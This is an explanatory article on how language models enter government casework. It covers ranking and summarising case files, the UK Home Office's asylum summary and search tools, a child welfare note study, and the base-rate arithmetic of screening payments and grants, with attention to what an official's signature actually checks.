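# Language models in public administration: how they shape official decisions and what a human signature adds

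## How language models entered government offices, and what a sign-off is

Public administration is the work of applying law and policy to particular people, firms and places, such as paying a benefit, issuing a building permit or awarding a contract. Much of it is reading and writing. An official reads an application and its supporting documents, compares them with the rules, and writes a decision. Since about 2023, government offices have used language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini, for some of this reading and writing. An official usually still signs the result, but what the signature adds depends a good deal on what the software did before the official saw the case.

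### What a language model does with a prompt

A language model is a computer system that has learned statistical patterns from large amounts of text and produces text in answer to a prompt. The prompt is everything the system receives for one answer, including an instruction, such as "summarise the medical evidence in this file on one page", and usually the file itself. The software breaks the prompt into words and pieces of words, calculates which pieces are likely to come next, adds one of them, and repeats the process on the longer text until the answer is complete. After the first training, developers adjust the system so that the likely continuation of an instruction is a useful response. Because the system works by choosing likely text, an answer can read well and fit the question but still be wrong. The system doesn't consult a statute or a case record unless someone has put that text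 in the prompt or connected the model to a database.

Government offices were automating casework long before this. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, divide public-sector systems into five types, and draw a line only where a technical difference changes what a citizen, an official or an auditor can do with the system:

- Hand-coded systems follow rules that programmers wrote. Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS, which handle eligibility for public benefits, belong here, and their failures typically came from rules that someone had coded wrongly.
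- Glass-box systems learn their rules from past data, but experts can still read those rules. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses a formula that gives each fact about a family a weight, and an auditor can inspect the weights.
- Black-box systems also learn one task from data, but even experts cannot usefully read what they have learned. Deep neural networks for face recognition are an example.
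- General-purpose systems learn from broad material first and take on particular jobs afterwards. Language models are of this type.
- Agentic systems are general-purpose models that developers have connected to other software, so that they carry out a series of steps by themselves. Estonia is rebuilding its government chatbot, Bürokratt, along these lines.

The older systems mostly need facts entered in fixed fields, such as age, income and months out of work. A language model can take in a doctor's letter as written. It is also easy to repurpose. Changing a system from scoring fraud to scoring hardship means collecting new data and training a new model, whereas an official can switch a language model from summarising documents to writing letters by rewriting one sentence of the prompt.

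A score of 14 on the Allegheny scale comes without reasons, while a language model that recommends refusing a claim will also write a paragraph explaining why. Rystrøm and colleagues see both a benefit and a risk in this. The paragraph may contain a statement that an official can test, for instance that the file lacks proof of residence, regardless of what produced it. But the model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation may not reflect what drove the recommendation. Fluent prose may also persuade an official more than a number would, and so increase automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it independently. Testable reasons seem to be a real improvement, but only if the official checks them against the file.

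The Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, describes two chatbots that illustrate the contrast. The state of Georgia built a conventional one from 30 questions, each with an answer that experts had written in advance. New York City piloted one that ran on a language model. Journalists asked it whether an employer could take a cut of workers' tips, and it gave them an answer that nobody in the city government had read. The answer began with "yes", which is wrong under federal law.

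### How the models came in, and how far

An office that wanted a risk score had to gather past cases and find someone to train a model on them. Offices can now get a language model ready-made from an outside company and, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, need neither their own training data nor specialist engineers. But they give up control, because they cannot fully inspect how the vendor trained the model. They may also be tempted to rely on the vendor's general test results instead of testing the model on their own cases.

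Some government use of language models probably began with individual staff. The Roosevelt Institute compares two surveys. In October 2023, mayors reported that 2% of cities were using AI, and in September 2024, more than half of senior government workers said they used it regularly. Different groups answered different questions, so the gap is only suggestive, but it fits a pattern of employees using chatbots before their employers have a policy on them.

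The fullest source of official figures here is the US federal inventory of AI uses, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the agencies, compiles each year. The 2025 inventory, published in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses, up from 2,133 for 2024 and 710 for 2023, according to Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the year's growth at 69%. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts it at 105% because it starts from a lower 2024 total of 1,757. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not report their uses. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 of the listed uses as deployed or piloted.

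Part of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to new reporting of research projects rather than any major change in actual use, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Elsewhere, the count lags behind use. The FBI listed 50 uses in January 2026, but within months its chief AI officer spoke of 139 approved uses, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026).

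It is harder to say how many of these uses involve language models, since the total also covers image recognition, fraud scoring and much else. The clearest figures are for 2024 and come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), GAO counted 282 generative uses among 1,110 AI uses at 11 agencies, or about a quarter, up from 32 among 571 the year before. Generative AI includes software that makes images, so the category is somewhat wider than language models. Das and colleagues find that generative AI made up more than half of the 2025 entries on information technology and on human resources.

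These shares very likely understate everyday use. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies report off-the-shelf commercial products in bulk, because individual entries would be impracticable. An official's use of Copilot to summarise a long report therefore gets no entry of its own. On the bulk form, 86.7% of agencies reported using off-the-shelf AI to summarise long reports, up from 39.0% in 2024. Das and colleagues suspect that some of the increase comes from the form itself, on which an agency answers yes once for all its staff. According to FedScoop, an OMB official told a conference that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026), an article in the trade magazine FedTech, reports that the veterans department's internal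 tool, VA GPT, has over 95,000 users. None of these numbers measures how many decisions about citizens involved a model.

Other governments keep registers too, and Das and colleagues cite a 2024 report that found 69 active ones worldwide. In *From the firm- to the application-level*, Castellacci (2026) draws on the American inventory, the United Kingdom's register of algorithmic tools and a set of corporate cases, and finds that the uses are heavily concentrated on efficiency, meaning saving time and cost or improving internal decisions. South Korea's science ministry has set up a team to build agentic systems for administrative work, according to Global Government Forum, and the government also plans to use AI to generate summary tables for budget requests.

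Research has not kept up. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 widely cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025. Only 11 studied general-purpose systems, none studied agentic ones, and 50 gave too little detail to identify the type of system. These counts don't show which systems offices use, but they do mean that much of the evidence on officials and machines comes from risk scores and may or may not apply to software that writes text.

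### What a signature should supply

An administrative decision is a decision by a public body that settles someone's right, duty, benefit, contract or funding, such as a refusal of a disability benefit. Answering a question about opening hours doesn't count because it settles none of these. Rules seldom settle every case in advance. An official has discretion when the rules leave a choice between lawful outcomes or use a term that calls for judgment, such as "exceptional hardship". Statutes commonly give the power to decide to a minister, an agency head or a board. Since these cannot handle thousands of files, they delegate the power, which means passing it down to particular officials within set limits. Because of these limits, an officer may be able to approve a small grant but have to send a large one to someone more senior.

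Sign-off is the formal act by which an authorised official adopts an output as the public body's own. It can be an ink signature or a click on a button. People expect four things from it. It supplies authority, because the signer, unlike the software, holds delegated power. It should also give someone a chance to notice a mistake and stop the decision. It attaches reasons to the result, which administrative law in most democracies requires for consequential decisions. And it identifies a person who answers for the outcome to a superior, a court or the citizen.

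An official who signs a decision gives it authority and becomes answerable for it, even without having opened the file. The signature also serves as a check only if the official examined the case in a way that could have changed the result. Without such an examination, the sign-off is nominal, meaning that the decision is formally in order but nobody in the office has weighed the reasons it gives. The signer is still answerable, a position that Rystrøm and colleagues call a "moral crumple zone". They borrow the term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, and it describes a person absorbing the blame for a system over which they had little control.

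### One case, from intake to appeal

Suppose a warehouse worker with a back injury claims a disability benefit. His file holds about 80 pages, made up of a form, hospital records and letters from two doctors. Offices differ in detail, but an ordinary case goes through roughly these steps.

| Step | What the office does | Where a model can enter | What the signing official sees |
|---|---|---|---|
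| Intake | Registers the claim and checks that the documents are complete | Extracts facts from letters, fills in fields, chooses a queue | The filled-in fields |
| Summary | Condenses the 80 pages | Writes the summary | The summary, and the file only if the official opens it |
| Score or flag | Marks the claim as urgent, simple or doubtful | Assigns the label from free text; a statistical score may do this instead | A label or number, or just the order of the queue |
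| Recommendation | Proposes to grant or refuse | Proposes an outcome and argues for it | A proposal with fluent reasons |
| Draft | Writes out facts, rule and reasons | Writes the whole decision | A finished text that awaits approval |
| Signature | Adopts the decision | Needs no model | Whatever the earlier steps passed on |
| Notice | Informs the claimant and explains how to appeal | Simplifies or translates the letter | Often nothing, since the letter leaves after the signature |
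| Appeal | Has a different official or a tribunal look again | Summarises the file and the grounds of appeal | The first decision, perhaps with a new summary |

Suppose the model's summary leaves out a sentence in the second doctor's letter saying that the man cannot sit for more than twenty minutes. The recommendation, which is based on the summary, is to refuse because he can do desk work. The draft states this clearly and cites the right rule. The official who signs may take the agreement between the summary, recommendation and draft as confirmation, although all three have the same omission. The official could find it only by checking the original 80 pages.

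Summarising, sorting, flagging and drafting are routine tasks, meaning repeated steps in case handling. A model has an advisory role when it proposes options, assesses evidence or recommends a course to an official who decides. In the table, only the recommendation is plainly advisory. The distinction describes what an office asked the software to do, but it is a poor guide to how much the software influences a decision, as the missing sentence shows. Sorting is also a routine task that can influence decisions. Das and colleagues describe models at the US Social Security Administration that pick out disability claims very likely to succeed, so that staff can decide them quickly, and others that flag probable errors for closer review. A human makes every final decision, but by then the models have already affected how closely each claim is examined.

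### Three levels of human involvement

Offices also differ in how they involve officials. Some require approval of each case, so no decision takes effect until an official has signed it. Others use supervision of a stream, in which the system handles cases continuously while an official watches the totals, examines a sample or takes over the cases that the software sets aside. Some American benefits platforms worked partly in this way, with caseworkers reviewing samples of the output before decisions became final. Others have no human step, so the output takes effect directly and a person looks at it only if somebody complains. European and UK data protection law has special rules for such decisions.

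A signature covers different things at different levels of human involvement. Someone who approves each case is responsible for the decision on the warehouse worker's claim. A supervisor is responsible for a procedure and its error rate, and may never have heard of him. If the process has no human step, the last person to sign was whoever put the system into service, possibly years earlier. Agentic systems make case-by-case approval harder to sustain, because the reviewer sees the end product but not the dozen steps across several databases that led to it. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that oversight of such systems has to happen while they run.

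The public record now contains less information about which level applies. For the 2024 inventory, OMB asked agencies whether each system could act without direct human involvement, and more than 60% of the answers were no. OMB dropped the question for 2025. Das and colleagues also closely read the fuller entries for riskier systems and found that agencies often name who may review or correct an output but rarely explain how an officer weighs it against the other evidence in the file. Without that explanation, a reader cannot tell whether the review is a real check or a nominal sign-off.

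## Ranking applications and summarising case files

When a language model ranks applications, the official may never see most of them, whereas the official who signed the warehouse worker's refusal could have opened the 80 pages. Offices still have good reasons to want a ranking. Suppose a city has money for 100 home-repair grants and receives 1,000 applications. Five officials reading 200 each might need weeks, and applicants with a strict reader would do worse than those with a lenient one. A model could read all 1,000 much faster, with the same instructions for each.

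### From criteria to a shortlist

The city's rules may give priority to "households in greatest need", and somebody has to turn that phrase into a prompt before the model can rank applications. If the prompt doesn't settle whether a leaking roof over a baby's bedroom outranks a broken boiler in a pensioner's flat, the model will still produce a ranking, even though nobody in the city has decided which should come first.

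The model then extracts facts from each application, such as income, household size, the state of the building and any illness. Some are in form fields and others are in letters. If only a doctor's letter mentions that a child has asthma, the family's place in the list depends on the model extracting that fact. Missing facts also cause trouble, because the model can easily record "no illness" and "no mention of illness" in the same way.

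The model uses these facts to score or rank the applicants. Alternatively, the office can use the model only to extract the facts, and calculate the scores with a fixed formula whose weights an auditor can read. The office then sets a cut-off, in this case after the hundredth place because it can fund only 100 applicants. The official gets a list of 100 names, perhaps with a paragraph about each, and approves it.

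### Scoring one by one, or comparing pairs

Scoring applications one at a time takes 1,000 runs of the prompt and gives each applicant a score with its own reasons. But applicants often get the same score. If 60 applicants get a 9 or a 10 and another 110 get an 8, the office's tie-break will decide which of those 110 get the last 40 grants.

The same application may also score an 8 today and a 7 tomorrow, because models usually generate text with some randomness. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, though this makes wrong answers more repeatable too. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, set it to 0.1 for part of a study of child welfare notes to get more consistent output.

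The other method is to show the language model two applications and ask which has the stronger claim. A thousand applicants make 499,500 possible pairs (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2). An efficient sorting procedure needs fewer than 10,000 of them, but it relies on consistent answers. If the model picks Ahmed over Baker, Baker over Chen and Chen over Ahmed, no order fits all three results. A procedure that tolerates such inconsistencies compares each applicant with several random opponents and then fits a Bradley–Terry model. This estimates a strength *s* for each applicant, chosen so that the chance of the language model picking A over B is close to *s*(A) ÷ (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

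Pairwise comparison suits a competition for a fixed number of grants, because it forces a choice between two applicants who would both have scored 8. It is a poor fit for an entitlement, because the law gives the benefit to everybody who meets a condition, however strong other people's claims are. It also makes it harder to give reasons for a refusal. An applicant can check the statement "the application contains no estimate for the roof" against her own papers, but she can do little with a statement that she lost 14 of 20 comparisons with other applicants.

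### What can tilt the order

Language models learn from text in which names, districts and schools often appear alongside judgments about the people connected with them. A name may therefore affect an applicant's ranking even if the prompt never mentions ethnicity or sex. An office can test for this by changing only the name on a copy of an application, running both versions, and recording how much the rank changes. It should do this with many applications, since a single score can shift by chance.

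Even a small effect can matter. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, and the top 10% get grants. If the model lowers a small group's scores by an average of 0.3 points, only about 6.9% of that group will get grants. The group loses nearly a third of its grants, and an official reading individual assessments would be very unlikely to notice the penalty.

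Removing names is the obvious remedy, but it can lead a model to misread a case file. Moon and colleagues anonymised their notes before giving them to a model. When a family's plan required one particular parent to do something, the model counted the requirement as met no matter who did it. A human reader could generally tell from pronouns and context which parent a note was about. Removing names also may not remove the cue, since a school or a district can reveal much the same information.

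The effect of presentation order is easier to check, at least for pairs. The office runs each comparison twice, swapping the order of the applications the second time, and treats a changed answer as a tie. If the office pastes 50 applications into one prompt, there are too many possible orders to try, so the best it can do is shuffle the applications several times and see how much the result changes.

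The wording of a prompt can also affect a ranking. Moon and colleagues tried several versions of their prompt because small changes of format can make a model's performance fluctuate, a problem researchers call prompt brittleness. In a ranking, this is most likely to affect applicants near the cut-off. If changing "greatest need" to "most urgent need" would replace 15 of the 100 names, 15 grants depend on a phrase whose effect no official considered.

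A ranking model may also favour applications that a language model helped to write, because text from the same or a similar model tends to fit the ranking model's own patterns well. An office has to measure whether this happens in its own system, for instance by having a model rewrite a set of applications without changing any facts and then ranking both versions. If the rewritten versions rank higher, grants are moving towards people who use chatbots and away from people with the same need who write by hand or in a second language.

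### The 900 applications outside the shortlist

Now suppose the model shortlists 100 of the city's 1,000 applicants, and 80 of them are among the 100 strongest. The other 20 places go to weaker applicants, and the 20 strong applicants who missed out are among the 900 whom the official doesn't see. The model has classified 960 of the 1,000 applicants correctly, so it does very well on accuracy, a common measure, at 96%, but it has missed a fifth of the people the programme was meant to find.

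If a model shortlists 100 applicants, 20 of them wrongly, and leaves out 20 strong ones, a reviewer who recognises every wrong entry will remove 20 names and keep the 80 correct ones. The 20 strong applicants will still be left out, because the reviewer never opens their files. How many of the wrong entries an ordinary official would catch is a separate question.

The office could check a random sample of the rejections. A reviewer who read 90 of the 900 would find 2 of the 20 strong applicants on average (90 × 20 ÷ 900), and about one check in eight would find none. To expect to find half of them, the office would have to read 450 files, which would take up much of the time the ranking saved. Random checks are better for measuring the problem than for fixing it, and a small check gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer found 2 strong applicants in 90 rejections, the total among all 900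 could be anywhere from a handful to around 70.

Reading the 90 applications just below the cut-off would probably recover more people if most of the model's mistakes are close to the cut-off. They may not be, because a family whose asthma letter the model missed can fall to place 700, far below the near misses. To recover people and estimate how many it is losing, an office needs to check both the near misses and a random sample.

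### What a summary leaves out

Summaries create a similar problem inside a single file. A 50-page interview transcript might run to 15,000 words, so a one-page summary of 400 words is less than 3% of its length. If the file is too long for one prompt, the software may summarise it in parts and then summarise those summaries, so a detail can be lost at either stage.

Summaries leave out some facts and make others less precise. A man's statement that he "cannot sit for more than twenty minutes" may become "some difficulty sitting", which is true but doesn't help an official decide whether he can do a desk job. A witness's "I think it was March" may become "March". The model can select the facts relevant to the legal question only if the prompt states that question, and the official may not know which question will matter until late in the case.

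In ETHOS's *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025), Harvard computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena Glassman contrast summarising with looking things up. An office can write questions about its food-safety rules, collect the correct answers and count a model's errors. A summary often has no single correct answer, because information that is irrelevant to one task may be essential to another. In their example, a caseworker uses a summary to check somebody's history quickly. If the summary leaves out that the person supports a relative with a severe chronic illness, the caseworker may make wrong assumptions about the person's time and money.

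Omissions from a summary are harder to catch than false statements. If a summary gives the date of an arrest as 2019, the official can search the transcript for the arrest and see that it was in 2021. The official can find an omission only by reading the source with the legal question in mind, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. For example, a claimant may contradict himself on a date and explain the mistake two pages later. A summary that keeps the contradiction and drops the explanation contains no false sentence, but it could lead the official to doubt his credibility.

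Doshi-Velez and Glassman conclude that tests before launch can reveal that a summariser is bad but can't prove that it is good. They propose software that helps the reader inspect what the summary left out, for instance by grouping the excluded text by subject so that an official can skim the groups and spot one that belongs in the summary. They consider it weaker to ask the model to summarise what it left out, because that second summary can also be wrong. Grouping looks promising for thousands of public comments, where much of the excluded text is greetings and repetition. But in a single asylum interview the decisive sentence may occur only once, and it isn't clear that grouping would make it stand out.

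### A test on child welfare notes

The child welfare study measured how well a model handles long, untidy files. Moon and colleagues worked with an agency in a large Canadian city that was concerned about staying involved with some families longer than necessary. The agency gave them records of 720 families, including 52,748 caseworker notes on visits, calls and emails. Most families also had a service plan, which sets out objectives and concrete activities, such as a father learning ways to control his anger. The researchers wanted to know whether software could track a family's progress on the plan from the notes.

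The researchers first used BERTopic, a program that groups texts by subject, and found that plans and notes shared themes such as parenting, health, custody and conflict. They then drew 100 cases, 25 from each of four bands of duration, and gave the notes to Llama 3.1, a language model small enough to run on a local computer, so that sensitive records didn't have to leave it. They prompted the model to summarise each note and then answer yes or no to whether the summary indicated progress or work on a particular activity. The lead author also read and labelled all 6,031 notes, and took the unclear ones to two co-authors who worked at the agency.

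| Length of case | Agreement with the human labels | Cohen's kappa | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 0.60 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 0.55 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 0.40 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 0.47 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

Cohen's kappa adjusts the observed agreement for chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the shortest cases, chance alone would have produced agreement on about half of the labels, so the observed agreement of 80.4% gives a kappa of 0.60.

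The false positives are the most worrying results. In cases lasting 233 to 387 days, the model answered yes for 47% of the notes in which the human reader found nothing relevant to the plan. The longest cases were often long because new problems had made the plan outdated. For example, a plan might ask a parent to communicate better with a child, but then the parent is put under house arrest and can't visit. A mistaken yes in such a case makes the family appear to be working on a plan that no longer fits its situation.

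The model made some of its errors because it misunderstood terms. It treated general mentions of safety or support as relevant, missing the specific meaning of those words in child welfare work, and it failed to connect a hospital's acronym with an activity about mental health. The version of Llama 3.1 used is small and, by 2026 standards, old. A stronger model with a glossary of the agency's terms would probably avoid many of these mistakes, and Moon and colleagues accept that better prompts and access to expert material could help.

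A better model wouldn't settle what counts as progress, however. In one case the plan required the agency to connect two separated parents with a mediator, and the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating herself. The co-authors from the agency said that management might not count this as work on the plan, but that caseworkers, who often go beyond their formal duties to build trust, might well count it. Such disagreement is part of the case for software, because a family's treatment shouldn't depend on who reads the file. A model would make the labels more uniform by applying one interpretation everywhere, but the agency might not know which interpretation.

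Moon and colleagues still think the technique could show staff where a case is departing from its plan. When they used the model to sort the notes by theme, the longest cases had a growing share of notes on health, conflict and legal trouble that fell outside the plan. This is a useful signal for a supervisor with many families to watch. However, in this part of the study, people had read 6,031 notes and labelled which fell inside or outside the plan, and the researchers only spot-checked the themes.

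### The Home Office's asylum tools

Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, uses language models on a much larger scale. Officials who decide asylum claims work from interview transcripts that can exceed 50 pages and must compare each account with official notes on conditions in the person's country. The department has tried two tools. Asylum Case Summarisation summarises the transcript, and Asylum Policy Search has a chat window that answers questions about the country notes.

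The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of a summary tool and a search tool from May to December 2024. Sixty officials used the summary tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, with 15 others working without it each time. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average. Fifty officials used the search tool and 30 didn't. Those who used it saved 37 minutes per case, about 25 of them while writing the decision. The officials recorded their own information, and the department chose the units by availability, so these are early estimates.

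The officials mostly liked the tools, though few of those who tried the summaries answered the survey. Of the 26 who did, about 20 said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, 17 wanted to go on using it, 11 thought it contained the right amount of information, and 6 weren't fully confident in it. Some complained that the summary didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot simple. Of the 39 who answered about the search tool, 79% were confident that it represented the country notes accurately, but only 54% said they would keep using it.

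A spot check found that decisions made with and without the tools were about equally sound. But technical specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases proceeded as usual. Officials in the pilot therefore saw only summaries that had passed an expert check. No interviewee felt that a summary had influenced a decision, but someone who relied on a summary and missed a fact wouldn't know to report it. The evaluation also found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but notes that the numbers were too small to test every group.

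The Home Office gave the search tool to all its asylum decision-makers in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026, according to the Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026). Both tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, campaigns against AI in immigration decisions and wants the department to suspend the tools, but many of its figures come from ministers' letters and freedom of information replies.

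Those replies include a later quality check. The Electronic Immigration Network's report *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* says that Home Office specialists examined 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 22% failed at first review. The specialists reviewed 56 doubtful summaries a second time, and 30 failed again, which is more than half of the 56 and 15% of the whole sample. Even 15% is above the pilot's 9%, but with only 203 summaries the margin of error runs from about 10% to 20%, and the department hasn't published how it drew the sample.

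The tests were also different. Under the department's marking rule, quoted in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a summary fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for factual consistency. They also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a bad relevance score alone can't fail a summary. In the pilot, specialists had removed summaries with missing information. The new test may well be more lenient on omissions, so the share of summaries with a serious gap could be higher than the failure rate.

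The department hasn't disclosed how many summaries it produced in those months. The Open Rights Group estimates about 70,000 cases, from an average of 17,515 a month, so the specialists checked roughly 0.3%. If each case had a summary and 15% were unfit for use, there would be about 10,000 bad summaries. Illingworth reports that the inbox where caseworkers can flag a bad one received seven messages in four months, which would be very few even if the estimate were far off. EIN adds that the search tool has no equivalent continuing check, and that a minister confirmed in August that the department had stopped testing it.

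Ministers' main answer is that officials still read all the evidence, and a monthly quality check covers whether they do. If so, an official has a fair chance of finding a fact that the summary lacks. But Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, say that nobody requires caseworkers to verify the output against the original, and Illingworth points out that the monthly check doesn't cover the summary itself. He also argues that the 23 minutes are minutes of reading the transcript, so the time saving exists only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. I don't think that follows completely, because

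 an official who already knows the outline of a story can read the full transcript faster without skipping any of it. The pilot recorded how long people took, which can't separate faster reading from less reading.

The claimant is best placed to notice an omission and can correct the interview record, but never sees the summary. The Home Office doesn't tell claimants that it has used the tools in their cases, which was one of the main points in a legal opinion that the Open Rights Group commissioned from three barristers in March 2026. According to *Home Office use of AI in asylum decisions may be unlawful*, a notice from Cloisters, the chambers of two of the barristers, the opinion concludes that aspects of the current use are likely to be unlawful. Its central argument, as EIN reports it, is that both tools give the decision-maker new text rather than merely indexing the existing material.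 The opinion is advice to a campaign group, not a court ruling, though the barristers say that applicants could use it to challenge decisions.

The UK borders inspector may examine the Home Office's asylum tools. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays a report that the inspector has asked the Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's topics. The inspector wouldn't confirm any topic. The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions, that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy, and that it will publish updated evaluations.

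The department needs to save time. If the summary tool saved 23 minutes on each of the 17,515 cases a month, as it did in the pilot, it would free about 6,700 hours, or the working time of some 45 officials. The department also has many new staff, who have the most trouble finding country information. EIN reports that 882 asylum decision-makers left between April 2024 and May 2025, an annual rate of 42.2%, typically after about 11 months in the job. A shorter queue would also let applicants know sooner whether they can stay.

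So far, the national figures don't show the gain. According to EIN, the Open Rights Group calculates that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. Staffing and the mix of cases may also have changed, so the tools didn't necessarily slow the work. But saving an official an hour on a case does little for an applicant whose file waits months to be picked up.

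Time saved on a first decision can also be lost later to an appeal. EIN reported in April 2025 that appeals were taking nearly 50 weeks on average, and Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* puts the backlog at a record 104,400. The judge in an appeal looks at the case afresh and may notice a fact that the first official missed. Immigration judges are now allowed to use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the evidence and list the disputed issues. Their instructions forbid using it for analysis, but a judge who starts from a summary will find it as hard as the first official did to notice what it leaves out.

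## Screening payments, contracts and grants

A payments office usually looks for the few records that have something wrong with them, whereas the home-repair office in the last section looked for the applicants with the strongest claims. Screening software applies a rule or a question to each record, such as an invoice, a contract or a grant description, and flags some of them. Somebody then investigates the flagged records, holds back the money or cancels the award.

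Many useful rules need only ordinary software, which can check, for example, whether an office has already paid an invoice with the same number. A language model helps when the question depends on meaning, such as whether an invoice for "site preparation" falls within a grant for flood repairs. But it also makes poorly defined questions easy to ask. An official can write "is this contract wasteful?" in a few seconds and get an answer for every contract, even though nobody has decided what counts as waste.

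The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the office does first. If it investigates before acting, an official spends some time on the case and the recipient may have to answer an email. If it withholds the money first, the recipient goes unpaid until someone reviews the flag. If it cancels the contract or grant first, the recipient has to appeal, and may have let staff go by the time the appeal succeeds.

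### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an agency makes 1,000,000 payments a year and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, are improper. In these cases the agency paid the wrong person or the wrong amount, or paid for something the rules don't allow. The agency's screen catches 80% of the improper payments and wrongly flags 2% of the proper ones. It produces 4,000 true flags (5,000 × 0.8) and 19,900 false ones (995,000 × 0.02), so only about 17% of its flags are right. Officials who spend 20 minutes on each of the 23,900 flags will need about 8,000 hours, or a year's work for four or five people.

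In general, if *p* is the share of payments that are improper, *c* the share of improper payments that the screen catches, and *f* the share of proper payments that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = (*p* × *c*) ÷ (*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

When *p* is small, the second term in the denominator dominates, because even a small percentage of a huge number of proper payments is a large number. The table shows the effect of changing one variable.

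| Screen | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 4,000 | 19,900 | 17% | 8,000 |
| Catches every improper payment | 5,000 | 19,900 | 20% | 8,300 |
| Wrongly flags 0.5% instead of 2% | 4,000 | 4,975 | 45% | 3,000 |
| Runs on a riskier group of 50,000 payments, 10% of them improper | 4,000 | 900 | 82% | 1,600 |

Catching every improper payment would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. Reducing the number of wrong flags would raise it much more, and so would using the same software on a group in which improper payments are common. A vendor's claim that its product "catches 80% of improper payments" is therefore of little use for estimating how much staff time the product will waste. Overall accuracy is even less useful, because software that never flagged anything would classify 99.5% of payments correctly,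 compared with 97.9% for the original screen.

The screen can still be worth running even though five flags in six are wrong. If the average improper payment is $1,000 and an hour of staff time costs $60, the agency can recover up to $4 million for about $480,000 of checking. But this calculation leaves out the effect on the 19,900 wrongly flagged recipients. Most of them may never notice if officials check the flags before anyone withholds money, but all of them will have to chase a missing payment if the software withholds payments automatically.

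Officials also have to check flags well enough to remove the false ones. If they wrongly uphold one false flag in ten, the agency will block 1,990 proper payments alongside at most 4,000 improper ones. Officials could uphold a false flag because they trust the software too readily (the automation bias described earlier) or because the recipient's explanation hasn't arrived yet.

The 1,000 improper payments that the screen misses are hard to count because they are among 976,100 unflagged payments. An auditor who checked 1,000 of these at random would expect to find about one that was improper, after some 330 hours of work. An agency will know fairly quickly how many of its flags are wrong, but it may have only a rough idea of how many improper payments it misses.

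### The US housing department's invoice tool

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) plans to screen what its grantees buy. It pays out roughly $77 billion a year to local governments, housing authorities, tribal bodies, charities and firms. FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (September 2026) reports that HUD's acting chief financial officer, Irving Dennis, told senators in July that the department doesn't know how grantees spend the money. He wants to use AI to get the invoice or contract behind every cheque a grantee writes to a vendor. Grantees could send in their data daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly.

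HUD tried the tool on 10 grantees, and Dennis called the pilot a "great success". In August he said that the technology was in place and he was working towards a launch on 30 September. Outsiders can't judge the pilot without knowing how many invoices the tool read, how many it flagged and how many of those flags were right. Ten grantees may also be too few to cover the range from a state government to a neighbourhood charity.

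Dennis's remarks don't make clear whether the tool uses a language model. He speaks of "AI and technology", which could mean older software that copies dates and amounts from invoices, a statistical model that looks for unusual prices, or a language model that interprets contracts. HUD has also awarded the data-analysis company Palantir a $500,000 contract for a wider grants system, but that doesn't show which technology this tool uses. FedScoop found no matching entry in the federal inventory of AI uses, though a source at the department said HUD was updating its list.

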